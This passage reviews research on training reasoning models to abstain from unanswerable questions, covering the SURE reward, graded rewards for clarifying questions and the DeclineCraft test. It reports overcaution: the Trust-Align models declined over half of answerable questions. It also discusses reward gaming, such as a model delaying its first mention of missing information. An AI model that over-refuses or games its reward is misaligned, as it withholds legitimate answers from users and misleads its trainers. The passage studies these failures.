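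People recognized both answerable and unanswerable questions better than chance, but they did better on answerable ones, especially in maths. They spent about as long on each kind, though each person answered only six questions, so the data would also fit a difference of roughly 15% in either direction. When more points were at stake, people took longer and were slightly more accurate.

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave reasoning models 1,000 questions and warned them in the prompt that information might be missing. Every model was worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse at abstaining than the human participants. The models' reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people chose between two labels, while the models had to decide for themselves to decline.

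Six of the reasoning models have an instruction-tuned counterpart. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between their scores for answering and abstaining, and Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes it. That conclusion is too strong, because the two versions of a model may differ in more than reasoning. The larger gap also doesn't show that training made abstention worse, since the gap would widen if training improved a model's answers and left its abstention unchanged.

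Another model checked the traces sentence by sentence for the first mention of missing information. This came within about the first quarter of the trace, so most of the reasoning followed it. Some of these early mentions may only repeat the warning in the prompt, but the pattern fits Li and Gu's payphone problem.

The new reward, called SURE, penalizes reasoning that continues after that point:

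reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of sentences in the trace and *k* is the position of the first one that identifies missing information. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, reasons for 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns 0.917. A wrong answer after those 12 sentences earns 0.417. A correct response always earns more than a wrong one, however long its trace, so the model can't profit by being brief and wrong.

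A model could still cheat by delaying its first mention of the gap. But the three models with about 4 billion parameters mentioned it at about the same point as before, and the one with 8 billion mentioned it earlier.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with two simpler rewards, training on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions each time.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Trace on unanswerable questions | Trace on answerable questions |
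|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens |
| Correct response only | −2 points | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens |
| Correct response, minus a length penalty | −9 points | 243 tokens | 275 tokens |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 tokens | 689 tokens |

SURE improved abstention by an average of 14.7% according to the abstract, while recall rose by 17.5 points according to the results section. It also shortened traces by 44%. But all three rewards gave credit for declining an unanswerable question and improved abstention, so SURE's extra term may have done more to shorten traces than to teach abstention.

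The result is still evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because these models reasoned for about half as long and abstained better. Much of the reasoning they lost therefore didn't help them recognize a bad question. The plain length penalty shows that cutting too much can do harm. After SURE, the models could still adjust their response length somewhat. When a prompt called the task very important, the three smaller models wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 more after training with the length penalty.

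The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions and used the same prompt, so it is not yet known how far the improvement generalizes to other benchmarks or prompts.

### Asking for the missing fact

"I don't know" is often not the most helpful reply to a user's incomplete question, such as what a 10-mile taxi ride costs when the only information given is a $3 starting fee. Tong and colleagues gave a different reward for each of five responses.

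| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What is the price per mile?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "3 + 10*r* dollars, where *r* is the price per mile" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming $2 a mile, $23" | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "$23" | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems were incomplete, and on the rest only a correct answer earned a reward. The next table compares this training with training that uses a correctness reward and with Song and colleagues' method, which rewards "I don't know". The first column shows an average score for handling incomplete problems, based on the same five categories.

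| Training of Qwen3-8B | Incomplete problems | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% | 37.1% |
| Correctness reward | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Graded reward | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

The graded reward kept most of the gain in maths and greatly improved the model's handling of incomplete problems. Its three-point lead over the "I don't know" reward is weaker evidence in its favour, because the test uses the same ranking of responses that the graded reward trained the model to follow. Its smaller loss on GSM8K is a better reason to prefer the graded reward, because that result doesn't depend on the ranking.

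The share of incomplete problems in the training data matters more than the choice between those two rewards. In shorter runs with the graded reward, Tong and colleagues varied only that share.

| Incomplete problems in training | Incomplete problems, score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

This is a clear trade-off. Each improvement in handling incomplete problems comes with a drop in accuracy on complete ones, and the last drop is eight points on both maths tests.

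### Obeying constraints without losing accuracy

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on correct maths answers alone made small models obey fewer constraints. One remedy is to reward models for obeying the constraints too, which Ren, He and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond the Trade-off* without help from a stronger model.

A program can check whether a reply is in JSON, but not whether it follows a certain author's style. To score constraints of the second kind, Ren and colleagues built up each instruction one constraint at a time. A reply to the version with a new constraint probably obeys it, while a reply to the previous version probably doesn't. They trained a small model on these pairs to estimate whether a reply satisfies a given constraint. The reward was the reply's average score across all the constraints in the instruction. The reinforcement learning also included over 6,000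 maths and science questions, with a reward for correct answers.

After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, rose from 61.7% to 71.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval. It also rose from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench, whose constraints differ from those used in training. Its average over six reasoning tests stayed at 52.0%, although its scores fell by 1.3 points on one year's AIME problems and 2.7 on the next year's.

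So better compliance doesn't have to reduce overall accuracy. But Ren and colleagues did not compare their model with one that spent all of this training on maths. That model might have improved at maths, so their training may still have left the model less accurate than it could have been. The scores also don't show whether the model learned to notice its violations or just to write replies with fewer of them.

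### Models that decline too much

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test based on the game Minecraft, provides the strongest evidence against easy remedies. It contains 700 questions answerable from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki and 300 about things that entered the wiki later. Models could use their own knowledge and five passages retrieved from the old copy. A typical unanswerable question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. A model should say that it doesn't know, and gets no credit for saying that copper horse armour doesn't exist.

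That rule affects what the test shows about thinking. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 models with thinking on and off. Without retrieved passages, thinking reduced correct abstention by 14 points on average, and over half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item exists. With passages, the average change was only −0.9 points. The findings on thinking change if a denial counts as an abstention. Thinking seems partly to have made models deny that things exist where, with thinking off, they had admitted they didn't know.

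They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain, giving each one retrieved passages. Two, called Trust-Align, had been trained to answer only from documents and abstain otherwise. The third, Abstain-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and name what was missing. The attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy figures that Thakur and colleagues report. The d' column shows how well each model told the two kinds of question apart.

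| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 1.1 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

The Trust-Align models declined most of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined more than half of the answerable ones, and their accuracy fell by more than half. They were poor at choosing which questions to decline. On the questions they attempted, they were about as accurate as the models they came from (52% against 50% for the smaller model and 57% against 61% for the larger). Declining the questions they were likely to get wrong would have raised those figures.

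Trust-Align had learned a stricter rule than this test requires, so some needless abstentions are expected. But the rule can't explain most of them, because for 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages that the model received included the one the question came from.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved all three models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting, rather than beyond what other models achieve. Other models did as well as Abstain-R1 or better on this test, but training still made it better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Its training used a special prompt, and that prompt alone made untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstain on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempt 75.9% of the answerable ones. With the same prompt, the trained model abstained on 87.7% and attempted 73.1%, which raises d', a measure of how well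 it separates the two kinds of question, from 1.4 to 1.8.

### What separates the two kinds of remedy

A remedy improves self-monitoring if the model gets better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it shouldn't, or its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR passes this test, because AUROC rose while accuracy stayed level. Abstain-R1 passes when the prompt is the same, and Trust-Align fails. For SURE and for Song and colleagues' mixture, the small loss of accuracy on answerable questions is encouraging, but full counts of needless abstentions would show whether they pass.

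The reward has to penalize needless caution. RLCR, for instance, gives a model less reward for always stating its average accuracy than for stating lower confidence in doubtful answers. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest, stating those figures gives an average reward of 0.45 per question, while stating 60% every time gives 0.36. In training for abstention, including answerable questions discourages needless refusals, since a model that declines them loses the reward. When half of Tong and colleagues' problems were incomplete, refusing became safer, and accuracy dropped sharply. OpenAI avoids the conflict by rewarding confessions separately, so an admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

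Training also works best when the model already has the information but isn't using it. The token probabilities in Damani and colleagues' experiment suggest this, as does Li and Gu's success with ten training steps on one example. A weak model may have less of this information. Song and colleagues' smallest model was trained on the same unanswerable problems as the others but learned to refuse only 1% of the altered maths problems.

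Some of the lost accuracy may come from flaws in the training data. Song and colleagues checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. If some of those were still solvable, the reward taught the model to refuse them. The altered problems also replaced ordinary ones, so the model got less practice at maths. Training on the full set of ordinary problems plus carefully checked unanswerable ones would show how much of the loss is avoidable. The largest model trained in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the loss may differ in the much larger models that most people use.
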